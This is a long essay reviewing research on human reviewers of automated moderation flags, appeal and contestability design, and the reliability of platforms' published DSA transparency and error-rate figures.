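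Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. When targets are rare, people miss more of them, mainly because they demand more evidence, while their sensitivity changes little. They may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. Some misses are hasty, and observers can catch them if allowed to correct their last response, so an undo button might help reviewers a little.

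For someone who reviews flags, the relevant rate is the share of flags that are correct, not the share of all messages that break a rule. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 57 students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or harmless. The researchers told them in advance how many of each to expect. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them. When 90% were cancerous, they wrongly called more than half of the harmless cells cancerous.

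In the invented service from the previous section, 8% of flags are correct at the low threshold and 86% at the high one, so its two queues roughly resemble these two conditions. If reviewers missed 51% of real violations at the low threshold, they would confirm only about 44,000 of the 90,000 the software flagged, fewer than the 60,000 the service would catch at the high threshold without review. If reviewers at the high threshold wrongly confirmed half of the false flags, about 5,000 innocent items a day would still lead to punishment.

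Moderators reading chats may do much better than students looking at cells. The direction of the error still matters for people like Jonas. A more precise detector sends fewer innocent people to review, but reviewers may expect those it does send to be guilty.

Expectations depend partly on feedback. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became reluctant to report rare targets. Without feedback, this reluctance disappeared in tasks such as spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder examples as targets when real ones became scarce. Epping's students also got no feedback during the main task, but they already knew the proportions.

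Moderators may learn little about whether their decisions were right, because many wrongly punished users never appeal. If real grooming becomes rare in such a moderator's queue, she might miss it, or she might start to see grooming in an ordinary message about tomorrow's training. Experiments on letters, cells and road hazards can't show which is more likely. A service would have to test its moderators on both real grooming and ordinary messages to find out.

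### Experiments on moderation itself

People can also decide in advance where an AI model may act, instead of checking each of its decisions. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules for a model that detects toxic comments. The model could report a comment only if it judged the comment toxic and the comment contained a keyword. The researchers compared this with the model acting alone and with manual rules that reported every comment containing a keyword. They used comments from Wikipedia, which resembled the model's training data, and from Reddit, which did not.

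The crowdworkers' rules made the model more precise on both sites. On Wikipedia, combining the rules with the model also worked better than manual rules. One of the most successful keywords there was "you", which would work badly as a manual rule, but the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. On Reddit, where the model was much weaker, the combination did no better than manual rules.

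The experiment shows that people without moderation experience can set useful limits for software. It doesn't show how much abuse they would miss, because the researchers measured only the quality and quantity of what the rules reported. The participants also had only a small bonus at stake. In a less formal trial, the researchers ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it produced too many false positives.

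*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes a related method for language models. A second model learns to predict when the language model is likely to be wrong, and those cases go to people. The method is for choosing which cases to hand over, but the earlier experiments suggest that what reviewers do with those cases is at least as uncertain.

In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a reviewer's real job. Twenty-five professional moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts, roughly twelve hours of work. For a third of the posts, the moderators saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the rule the post had supposedly broken. For the rest, they saw the relevant phrases marked in the post, with labels such as "target" and "dehumanizing comparison".

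Displaying the rule made no difference to the moderators' speed. The marked phrases saved them an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, and accuracy didn't change significantly. That would save nearly half an hour in six hours of review, which moderators could spend on difficult cases, though a manager could instead raise their quota.

Accuracy also held up when the explanations were wrong, which is more encouraging than the radiologists' results. But the explanations were wrong for only a fifth of the posts. Half of those posts were harmless, and the rest broke the rules for a different reason from the one displayed. The correct explanations came from people, because the best available software was too unreliable. The posts came from a public dataset, and nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from those they usually judge. The measure of accuracy was also imperfect,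 because the researchers compared professional moderators' decisions with crowdworkers' labels.

Most experiments are much shorter. In *ComplLLM* (2026), participants judge whether the last reply in each of 28 conversations with a language model is toxic, with different kinds of AI assistance. A reviewer who spends a minute on each flag would finish that many in about half an hour. A test this short can compare forms of assistance, but it doesn't show how a tired moderator responds to them in the sixth hour of a shift.

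### Which remedies improve accuracy

The argument for planted test cases is fairly strong. Laux's principles, described in the previous section, would support using them to measure reviewers, but planted cases can also change how people work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. About half the students also saw 50 planted displays that all contained a T. After each planted display, the software told them that it had contained a T and circled the letter. For these students, the planted displays raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%.

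The students then found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. They also took about a quarter of a second longer, on average, to decide that a display contained no T. A single block of practice displays, half of them with a T, worked about as well. Later experiments in the same paper suggest that planted cases help because people come to expect more targets, not because of the feedback alone.

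The benefit was largely limited to targets like the planted ones. A service that plants copies of last year's grooming messages may therefore help its reviewers find those messages without helping them recognise a new approach. Planted cases also take time to review, and in this experiment they made up a sixth of everything the students saw in that condition.

Helping people spot rare targets can also lead them to flag more innocent users. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers had tested earlier. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts of searches with feedback in which targets were common, and it also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. A fifth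 of the unlabelled blood cells were cancerous. When the researchers made half of the test images cancerous instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

In a high-precision queue, a service might need to do the reverse and plant harmless cases that look suspicious, such as a coach's group chat, so that reviewers come to expect more innocent users. But these experiments tested only planted cases that made people expect more targets, so a service should try this on a small scale first.

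Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy that reduced misses without causing many false alarms. They asked some participants to estimate how likely it was that each cell was cancerous, instead of answering yes or no. They then corrected each person's estimates, averaged nine of them and corrected the average with

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β,

where *p* is the original estimate, *f* is the corrected one, and α and β come from test images with known answers. If α and β were both 1, for example, an estimate of 30% would become about 54%, which is enough to turn a no into a yes.

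In a test where a fifth of the images showed cancerous cells, nine people voting yes or no missed 28% of those cells. The corrected group estimates missed about 9% and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the harmless cells. Correcting individual estimates without correcting the average was harmful, because single participants then missed about 60% of the cancerous cells. The full procedure could work for a sample of difficult cases, but having nine people read every flagged private message would be absurdly intrusive.

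Second reviewers have a weaker record. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second reader reduced the problem of rare targets and another in which it didn't. Epping's students help to explain why extra people can fail. When each person is more likely to miss a target than to find it, a majority vote makes matters worse. If a single person catches a target with probability *p*, at least two of three independent people catch it with probability

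*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is above zero but below one half. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, larger groups of students did in fact miss more.

The rule for combining reviewers matters as much as their number. Suppose two reviewers work independently and each catches 49% of violations. If both must agree to flag a case, they catch 24%. If either can flag it alone, they catch 74% but also flag more innocent users. A service could let either reviewer request a closer look but require both to agree on a ban.

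Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI explanations help people. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference to performance. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, and when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Newer systems may give more useful explanations, but experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways, and *AutoAnalysis* calls these comparisons exploratory. In the moderation experiments, explanations improved speed, or how much people liked the system, more than accuracy. Snapchat's moderators preferred the marked phrases by a wide margin but were no more accurate with them. Lai's participants did slightly worse on Reddit content when they saw a list of the words the model relied on, perhaps because it led them to choose common swear words that Reddit users often write harmlessly.

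The EDPS's warning about persuasive explanations has some experimental support. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment with crowdworkers that suggests wrong explanations can change people's minds about whether a post is hateful.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 paper which found that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI. Reviewers who rely less on the software aren't necessarily more accurate, though, since they may reject more correct flags along with the wrong ones. The evidence for simply making people wait is weaker, since a delay before answering didn't eliminate the problem of rare targets in the search experiments that Becker and colleagues review.

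There is less evidence for training. Airport screeners in many countries see fictitious weapons projected into real luggage, and those who score too low in a month must take remedial training. This identifies people who need help, but it doesn't show that the training works. The radiologists' results with wrong advice and with rare targets both suggest that experience alone doesn't prevent errors.

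| Remedy | Effect on accuracy | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Planted targets with feedback | More rare targets found; more false alarms in some experiments | Extra cases to review; little benefit for unfamiliar targets |
| Estimates from nine people, corrected with test cases | Far fewer misses and few false alarms | Nine people see each case |
| Second reviewers | Mixed; majority votes increase misses if most individuals miss | More staff time and less privacy |
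| Explanations | Larger gains from AI in 2026, no significant effect in 2024 or among Snapchat moderators | Marked phrases made moderators 7.4% faster |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Less overreliance, which may or may not mean fewer errors overall | An extra step in each case |
| Training | Unclear; experience reduces some errors but doesn't remove them | Time away from the queue |

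## What makes a decision contestable

Contestability is a person's ability to learn of a decision about them, challenge it and have it changed. It matters because that person often knows relevant facts that the reviewer lacks. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) found little guidance on what contestability requires. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), by the same researchers, draws a lesson from administrative law, which governs challenges to officials' decisions: people need enough information to challenge a decision and an effective process for doing so. An appeal button only lets them start that process and gives them no information about the decision.

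### From notice to repair

To contest a decision, users first need a notice they can understand. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im et al., 2023) describes an appeals tool that the researchers built with volunteer moderators on Reddit, where each community enforces its own rules. In a pilot, 4 of 88 ban messages gave no reason, apparently because of a software bug. Many people missed the reason even when the message gave one. Of the 34 people who completed the appeal form, 11 said they didn't know why the moderators had banned them. The researchers then changed the form so that users began by pasting in the reason.

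That helps only if the reason is specific. One Discord moderator told Wang and colleagues that the team notifies users that they have broken a rule but doesn't mention specific messages. Another said that users who object have to contact a moderator to find out more, so they must appeal before they know what they are appealing against. Someone who has written hundreds of messages can't defend them all. The service should therefore quote the rule, identify the message or picture, and say whether it also relied on something else, such as a link to another account.

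The appeal also has to work for someone who is locked out. If the form requires a login, a banned user can't reach it. A service could put the form on a public web page and email the user a case number, but it also needs to check who is writing, because a thief could use the same page to take over an account. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, based on interviews with people who had lost accounts, finds loopholes in both platforms' appeals that allow fraud and scams. It reports that transgender users and sex workers in particular faced significant barriers to getting their accounts back.

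An appeal form needs to let users add facts missing from the original decision. Specific questions help people who don't know what a moderator would consider relevant, and a free-text box lets them add anything the questions don't cover. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), warns that people also use such boxes to lie or to threaten staff. It adds that a service may face legal liability if important information arrives through a channel that isn't set up to handle it. For example, someone appealing an account block might mention that they are in danger, so a person has to read what users write.

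Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* lists questions for judging companies' appeals processes. One is whether the company says that at least one person who wasn't involved in the original decision reviews the appeal. Others cover the time limit, the role of automation, and whether the user can add information and gets reasons for the outcome. A company can formally satisfy all of these with a second reviewer who sees the same screen as the first. For the decision to be contestable, the reviewer also needs access to new facts and the power to reverse it.

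If the appeal succeeds, the service should put the user back where they would have been without the penalty. This includes restoring their posts, contacts and withheld earnings, as well as deleting the penalty from their record and correcting their risk score so that the next flag doesn't count as a second offence. If the service has told anyone else about the supposed breach, it should tell them about the mistake too.

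It should then correct whatever caused the error. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, recount how Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes because its software treated his surname as fake. (This is Kristen Vaccaro, not the Vaccaro who pooled experiments on people working with AI.) Facebook restored his name, but the system kept suspending other Native Americans with names like Lone Hill. Many appealed individually, but their appeals did not prevent further suspensions. Facebook changed the process only after the community went to the press.

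### Designing for challenges from the start

Some researchers argue that a service can't leave all of this until the end. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of AI in public spaces, summarises a 2019 argument by Almada that people should be able to intervene while developers are building a system, as well as after it has made a decision. In Jonas's case, an appeal could come only after the harm had happened, but youth coaches could have pointed out before launch that "writes to many children" describes their job.

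In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They model it on due process, the principle that authorities must treat people fairly before taking something from them. They distinguish precise rules from flexible standards, and procedural rights from substantive rights, which concern the result. A procedural right might give Jonas a hearing within a week. A substantive right might require the service to restore his account unless it had evidence beyond a shared tablet. Without a substantive right, a service could hear every appeal and never reverse a decision.

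Alfrink and colleagues (2022) make the broadest proposal. They define contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", and set out five features of such systems and six practices for their developers. The features are built-in safeguards, controls that let people adjust decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for users or outsiders to examine the system. An appeal button provides only the way to request review. The tools for outsiders could have helped Native American users most, because such tools would have shown a pattern that no single appeal revealed. But *Contestable Camera Cars* points out that nobody had validated the framework and that it lacked examples practitioners could easily apply.

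Atreja and colleagues cite Sarra, who proposes an exchange in which users can question the decision system and collect whatever they need for their challenge. Of the four proposals, this is the closest to a real hearing and would be the most expensive to run. All four are supported by good arguments about what a user might need, but not by evidence that services which adopt them make fewer mistakes.

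### What users think of appeals

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested different ways of appealing automated moderation decisions in a large online experiment. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants considered the decisions, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs did better on these measures than having no appeal.

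Atreja and colleagues note that the scenarios were hypothetical and that participants' appeals couldn't change the outcome, which always went against them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people feel when an appeal might succeed. It may still describe a common experience, because most real appeals can fail too. Moderators granted about one in ten appeals in the Reddit community where Atreja and colleagues later tested their tool.

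Perceived fairness is also a poor measure of whether an appeal process works. Vaccaro (2020) reports in *Configuration and control in social media systems* that control settings made users more satisfied whether or not the settings did anything. A service could presumably please some users with a fake appeal button too. A better test is how many wrong decisions the process corrects, although someone has to work out which decisions were wrong.

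In their written comments, the participants disputed the decision itself and also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and inconsistent enforcement. A reviewer who can only restore or remove a post can't address most of these objections, so a service would need to send such complaints to the people who write its rules and choose its software.

Many participants asked for a human to review their case. *What's the Appeal?*, a 2022 study that Lyons also led, found that people prefer a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review and a quick answer. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer human reviewers because they see them as easier to influence. In its online study, this preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their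 lives.

A reviewer who is easy to influence may favour good writers over innocent people. Human review can have other purposes, such as respecting the dignity of the person concerned. Vargas Penagos reports that Griffin and Stallman doubt this justification in moderation, given the poor working conditions of the people who would do the reviewing.

Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine two-hour workshops in which 33 users designed improvements to moderation. They came from groups that moderation had often harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. About two thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about it from a friend. The participants' ideas centred on more representation, better communication and more compassion, which largely concern how users are treated rather than the software. Because the researchers deliberately chose groups with bad experiences, the workshops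 can't show what most users want, and are more useful as a source of designs.

Wang and colleagues draw on two kinds of court system. In an inquisitorial system, the judge leads the investigation and collects the evidence, while in an adversarial system the two sides do this and the judge stays neutral. The researchers conclude that Discord communities mostly follow the inquisitorial model. Moderators read back through the chat, contact witnesses (sometimes without asking the person who made the report) and decide what counts as evidence. One moderator said they usually ignored messages marked as edited, although the edit might only have corrected a typo.

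People with something at stake may search harder for evidence than a volunteer with little time. But they may present it selectively, and not everyone has the same skills or tools. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend adding a few adversarial elements to the existing process. Users could say which moderator they want to avoid if they have a good reason, or let bystanders check whether someone has left out important messages. The researchers didn't test whether these ideas lead to better decisions, and the ideas mostly help the person who reports. They leave the involvement of the accused, which Jonas would need, largely to future work.

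### Whether reasons help offenders

Services can argue that notices should be vague because offenders could use the reasons to avoid detection. Some reasons help offenders more than others. If a service tells a user that his message on 3 May broke the rule against threats, he learns little, since he wrote the message. If he then stops sending threats, the rule has achieved its purpose. But an abuser who learns that the service identified him through a shared tablet can switch devices and continue the abuse.

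So the objection is strong for signals that an offender can change without changing the harmful behaviour, but weak for the content that broke the rule. Many notices leave out both the signals and the content.

Secrecy is also less effective against people with many accounts, who can change one thing at a time and see which accounts survive. A moderator told Wang and colleagues about two feuding users who had both created around 100 extra accounts. An innocent person usually has one account and can't run such an experiment. Vague notices may therefore only slow down a determined offender while leaving the innocent user with no defence. None of these studies measured how many more offenders escape when a service explains its decisions, so it is hard to say how much openness would help them.

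A service that accuses someone could disclose its evidence in stages. Wang and colleagues propose this approach, "progressive disclosure", for people who report abuse. The user first shares a limited part of a conversation, and moderators who need more must explain why. The user can refuse, but the report may then fail.

Everyone would learn the rule, the content in question, the penalty and whether software made the decision. On appeal, the service could ask about the more sensitive signals without revealing them. For example, it could ask Jonas whether anyone else uses the devices he logs in on. An abuser would learn from the question that devices matter, which he could probably have guessed, but not which device raised his score or by how much. The full evidence would go to an independent reviewer, much as the CJEU requires for alleged trade secrets.

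Some people still can't answer the decisive point because they never learn what it is. A reasonable limit would be that a service shouldn't permanently ban anyone based only on a signal it won't disclose even in outline.

Explaining a decision to a reported user can sometimes lead to retaliation rather than evasion. If only one child received a certain message, the sender would know from a quotation who reported him. Wang and colleagues suggest giving reported users more information when there is little danger of exposing the reporter. Where the danger is high, the service could describe the type of message to the user and let the reviewer see the original.

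### Too many appeals, and the burden on the wronged

A good appeal process might attract more appeals than moderators can read. Moderators permanently banned more than 4.9 million users from Reddit communities in 2021. Atreja and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of them appealed, volunteer moderators would face roughly 250,000 appeals.

Their tool reduces the number by making appeals slightly harder. A bot sends banned users a link to a form, and moderators don't see the appeal until the user has completed the form. The researchers tested this for four months in 2022 in r/pics, a picture-sharing community of more than 29 million users. They randomly assigned 880 people who appealed their bans to either the form or the usual process.

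| | Usual process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

The form typically took less than five minutes to complete. It cut the moderators' queue by 70%, while the number of successful appeals hardly changed. More than 90% of the people whose first message was abusive gave up, and people whose first message resembled earlier successful appeals were more likely to finish.

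That is a good answer to the flooding objection, but about two thirds of the people who weren't abusive also gave up. Only 24% of those sent to the form heard from a moderator, compared with 60% in the usual process. So few appeals succeeded in either group that the figures are compatible with the form having prevented around two in five successful appeals, or none. Atreja and colleagues also acknowledge that a form in English may have discouraged people who speak English as a second language.

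The form also suited guilty users who regretted their behaviour better than innocent ones. It had users describe what they had done and how they might act differently in future, so Jonas would have had to confess to something he hadn't done or risk seeming unrepentant. A service that wants to find its own mistakes should ask users what it got wrong and what evidence would show it.

A large number of appeals may also be worth reading. According to TSPA, people who appeal usually believe they did nothing wrong, and blatant offenders seldom appeal. This seems to conflict with the one-in-ten success rate of appeals on r/pics, though the moderators there were also judging remorse. Both could be true if many users broke a rule they sincerely disagree with.

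Even a short appeal form makes more work for someone the service has already wronged, and many such people never appeal. The burden is also unequal. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues cite research at Instagram which found that the software was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of people of colour. If every mistake requires an appeal, people of colour have to write more appeals.

*Contestability on the Margins*, a study of public services, suggests ways to share the work of contesting a decision. Organisations that already help people with applications could also help them appeal, if they had the resources, and the system could offer to connect people with them instead of only listing a phone number. The system could also ask for more information when a case is close to the threshold. Jonas was only just over the threshold for review, so one question about why he writes to children might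 have settled the matter before he lost anything.

A service should hear the user before it imposes a penalty it can't undo. It can restore a hidden post within seconds, but it can't recall a police report or bring back someone's lost customers. In urgent cases, a temporary block can protect others while the user responds. Contacting the user gives a real abuser some warning, so the service has to secure the evidence first.

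### One ban, two processes

Marta, a hypothetical history teacher, earns part of her living from lessons on a video service. One lesson contains forty seconds of 1930s propaganda, which a classifier flags as praise for extremism.

| What Marta needs | Weak process | Strong process |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She finds out when she can't log in | She gets an email when the service hides the video and pauses her uploads, before anyone decides on a ban |
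| Rule and evidence | "You broke our rules on dangerous content" | The text of the rule, the title of the lesson and the time at which the clip starts |
| Channel | A form inside the account she has lost | A public page that she opens with a case number and a code sent to her phone |
| Room to explain | A button marked "Disagree" | A question about the purpose of the clip, and a free-text box |
| Reviewer | Someone who sees the clip, the score and the first decision | Someone new who watches the lesson before seeing the score, and can reverse the decision |
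| Restoration | The account returns, with a strike on it | The video, uploads and withheld earnings return, and the strike disappears |
| Correction | None | Staff look for other lessons with the same footage and reopen those cases |

In the weak process, Marta doesn't know which of her 200 lessons caused the ban, and the form wouldn't let her explain it even if she did. In the strong process, she can write "The class analyses this speech from minute six onwards", and the reviewer can skip to minute six and see that she is right.

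A real propagandist would learn from the same notice exactly which forty seconds to cut, and in his case the service would want them cut.

The strong process might take half an hour of staff time, and it can still go wrong. If Marta teaches in Hungarian and the reviewer relies on the same poor translation that caused the classifier's error, she may lose her channel even though the process treated her courteously.

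## What services' published figures and field studies show

People outside a video service can rarely see how it handled a ban like Marta's. EU law does require the largest services to publish how many such decisions they make, how much of the work they automate and how many users win on appeal. But the companies produce almost all of these figures themselves, and outsiders can check only some of them.

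### What the Transparency Database records

Online platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal details, to the DSA Transparency Database, a public archive that opened in September 2023. Each statement covers one decision, and in it the platform reports whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

Platforms can interpret these categories differently. One service could record Jonas's suspension as not automated because a reviewer chose it, and another as partly automated because she relied on a score. The statements also don't identify the post or the user, so a researcher can't look up the content and judge whether the decision was right.

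*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) summarises the problems that Kaushal and colleagues (2024) and Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) found in the database's early records. Platforms often chose vague categories and cited a breach of their terms without naming the rule. X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but didn't mark the corresponding decisions in the database as fully automated.

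The database also has no field for actions against accounts rather than posts. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, explain that platforms have to enter these as "other" and describe them in free text. Bans, usually the most serious decisions, are therefore among the hardest to count.

The Commission has since tried to make the figures easier to check. Under a common template, transparency reports now use the same categories as the database, so anyone can compare the two, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The first reports came out in early 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared them with all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in those six months.

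The researchers counted own-initiative actions, which a platform takes under its terms without an official notice from outside. The counts in each platform's report and in the database should match, and they roughly do for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. But LinkedIn's report contains about 27 times as many of these actions as the database, Snapchat's about 29 times as many, and YouTube's about 180 times as many for users' content. X reported 20.9 million such actions but submitted no statements about them to the database. It submitted about 220,000 statements on illegal content, almost all concerning "synthetic media". X marked nearly all of these as handled without automation on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

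The contradictions about automation also persist. Facebook and Instagram still marked no decisions as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated and none as automatically detected, but its report describes very high levels of full automation. The database therefore doesn't reliably show how often a person was involved in these services' decisions.

If a company's two sources contradict each other, at least one is wrong or they use different definitions. Both could be wrong even when they agree, because the company supplied both. Tessa and colleagues therefore propose a second check, in which regulators or approved researchers compare the database with the platform's internal data.

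### Error rates with different meanings

The new template also requires services to report how well their automated tools perform. The table shows figures Trujillo and colleagues collected for four services, covering July to December 2025. Recall is the share of real violations that the software finds.

| | Facebook | TikTok | YouTube (users' content) | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-initiative actions in the database | 183.9 million | 169.2 million | 0.17 million | None |
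| Own-initiative actions in the report | 171.8 million | 258.7 million | 30.0 million | 20.9 million |
| Automated decisions | None fully automated in the database; extensive automation in the report | 91% fully automated in the database | Much more automation in the report than in the database | Almost none in the database |
| Stated precision | 96% | 97.6% | 86.4% | 99.8% |
| Stated recall | 52% | 93.8% | 0.15% | 98.7% |
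| Error figures given by | Language (all 24 official EU languages) | Country | Country | Language (7 languages) |
| Reviewers' languages | Meta lists all its reviewers as proficient in English | Country codes in place of seven language codes | 6,024 reviewers listed without a language | More English speakers than reviewers in total |

These figures don't support a ranking, because the services seem to have measured different things. For example, Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, although its software missed almost half of the violations. Accuracy is the share of all items that the software classifies correctly, including those that break no rules. Both figures can be true because most posts break no rules. If one post in 10,000 broke a rule, software that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

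If *p* is precision, *r* is recall and *b* is the share of violations among the items tested, then

1 − accuracy = *b*[(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*].

TikTok reported an accuracy of 91.8%. If its three figures describe the same items, about 96% of those items must have been violations. Violations must have made up 1% or less of the items Facebook tested. Apparently, Facebook tested its software on something like the ordinary flow of posts, while TikTok used items that nearly all broke the rules.

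TikTok's recall of 93.8% also matches the share of all violating content that its automated systems acted on without human review, as reported by Social Media Today, a trade news site. If TikTok used this share as its recall, violations that neither software nor staff ever found wouldn't count as misses.

Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items. With its precision of 94% and recall of 95%, the lowest possible accuracy is

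1/(1/*p* + 1/*r* − 1),

or about 90%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged the three figures separately over countries or tools. YouTube's recall is also hard to take literally. If software took most of its 30 million actions, a recall of 0.15% would mean that YouTube missed billions of violations in six months.

Even with high precision, automated moderation can wrongly sanction many users. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in that half-year. A 2.4% error rate among the automated removals would mean about 2.5 million mistakes. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how TikTok determined which removals were correct. If it counted every removal as correct unless a user successfully appealed, it would have missed most of the mistakes that nobody challenged. The 112 million also include comments for the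 first time, so comparing them with earlier totals would exaggerate the growth.

Meta publishes a second figure, "enforcement precision", which it defines as the share of all removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In Meta's EU report, the precision of automated tools is 96% and 97%. Both sets of figures can be accurate because they cover different places, periods and decisions, but a company that can choose between them will probably quote the higher one.

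Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That could still be a large number of posts, because people posted hundreds of billions of times in the quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. About one removal in ten was a mistake, which is the more relevant figure for a user whose post has disappeared.

A company has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, so it has probably made at least as many as it reports. Its figures are also good evidence of how it chooses to work. For example, there is no obvious reason to doubt TikTok's statement that software makes more than nine in ten of its removals on its own.

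### Fifty million reversals

Over two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). As the earlier arithmetic showed, a reversal rate can't be used as an error rate. The total is still important because it shows how often platforms changed their own decisions after a complaint.

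In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). If that finding is right, Meta's reversal figures leave out users who would have won if they had been able to make their case.

Services also classify the results differently. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Pinterest reported partial reversals. If another platform restores a picture but limits it to adults, it has to count this as a full success for the user, count it as a failure, or leave it out.

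The reversal rate can be nearly meaningless when a service classes most appeals as invalid. *Report Appeals*, from WordPress.com's owner Automattic, covers appeals against the company's decisions on earlier reports. Automattic approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid. The reversal rate is zero with or without the invalid appeals, but without them it is based on only two cases.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

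Users can also take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The Commission doesn't separate cases in which the bodies examined the content from cases in which the platform never supplied it.

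Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers roughly 10,300 decisions. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform's decision followed its own rules. If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, as it did in 7,378 cases. It overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of the 2,907 cases it could review, or 59%. Counting the defaults as reversals would raise the rate to 88%.

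| Dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned after review | Decisions by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About two thirds |
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About one third |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | The vast majority |

Most of the reviewed cases concerned content that someone wanted the platform to remove. The overall rate of 59% therefore mainly reflects alleged false negatives and is a poor measure of how often platforms punish innocent users. Campaign groups also submitted many of these disputes, and they had good reason to pick strong cases.

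Hardly anyone who took a dispute over a suspended account to the centre got a real review. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, its largest category. More than 4,600 of them involved Meta, which supplied the content in fewer than 100 of those cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the user's profile text.

This kind of review also works badly for some bans. The centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, but if a service suspends someone because they share a tablet with another user, there may be no such content. The outside reviewer would need the record that links the two accounts, which the platform may be even less willing to send.

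The system can be slow even when it works. The centre took 65 days on average to decide. In December 2025, a photographer in Czechia complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude that followed its rules on blurring. The centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

The centre's decisions aren't binding, and it says platforms don't consistently tell it what they did afterwards. It had made more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

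### An outside check on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes its moderation labels as they appear, and posts are public too, so outsiders can check many of the decisions without asking for data. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app may hide the post, show a warning first or only display the label. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 10.7 million labels that the company's default moderation service applied to posts in 2025.

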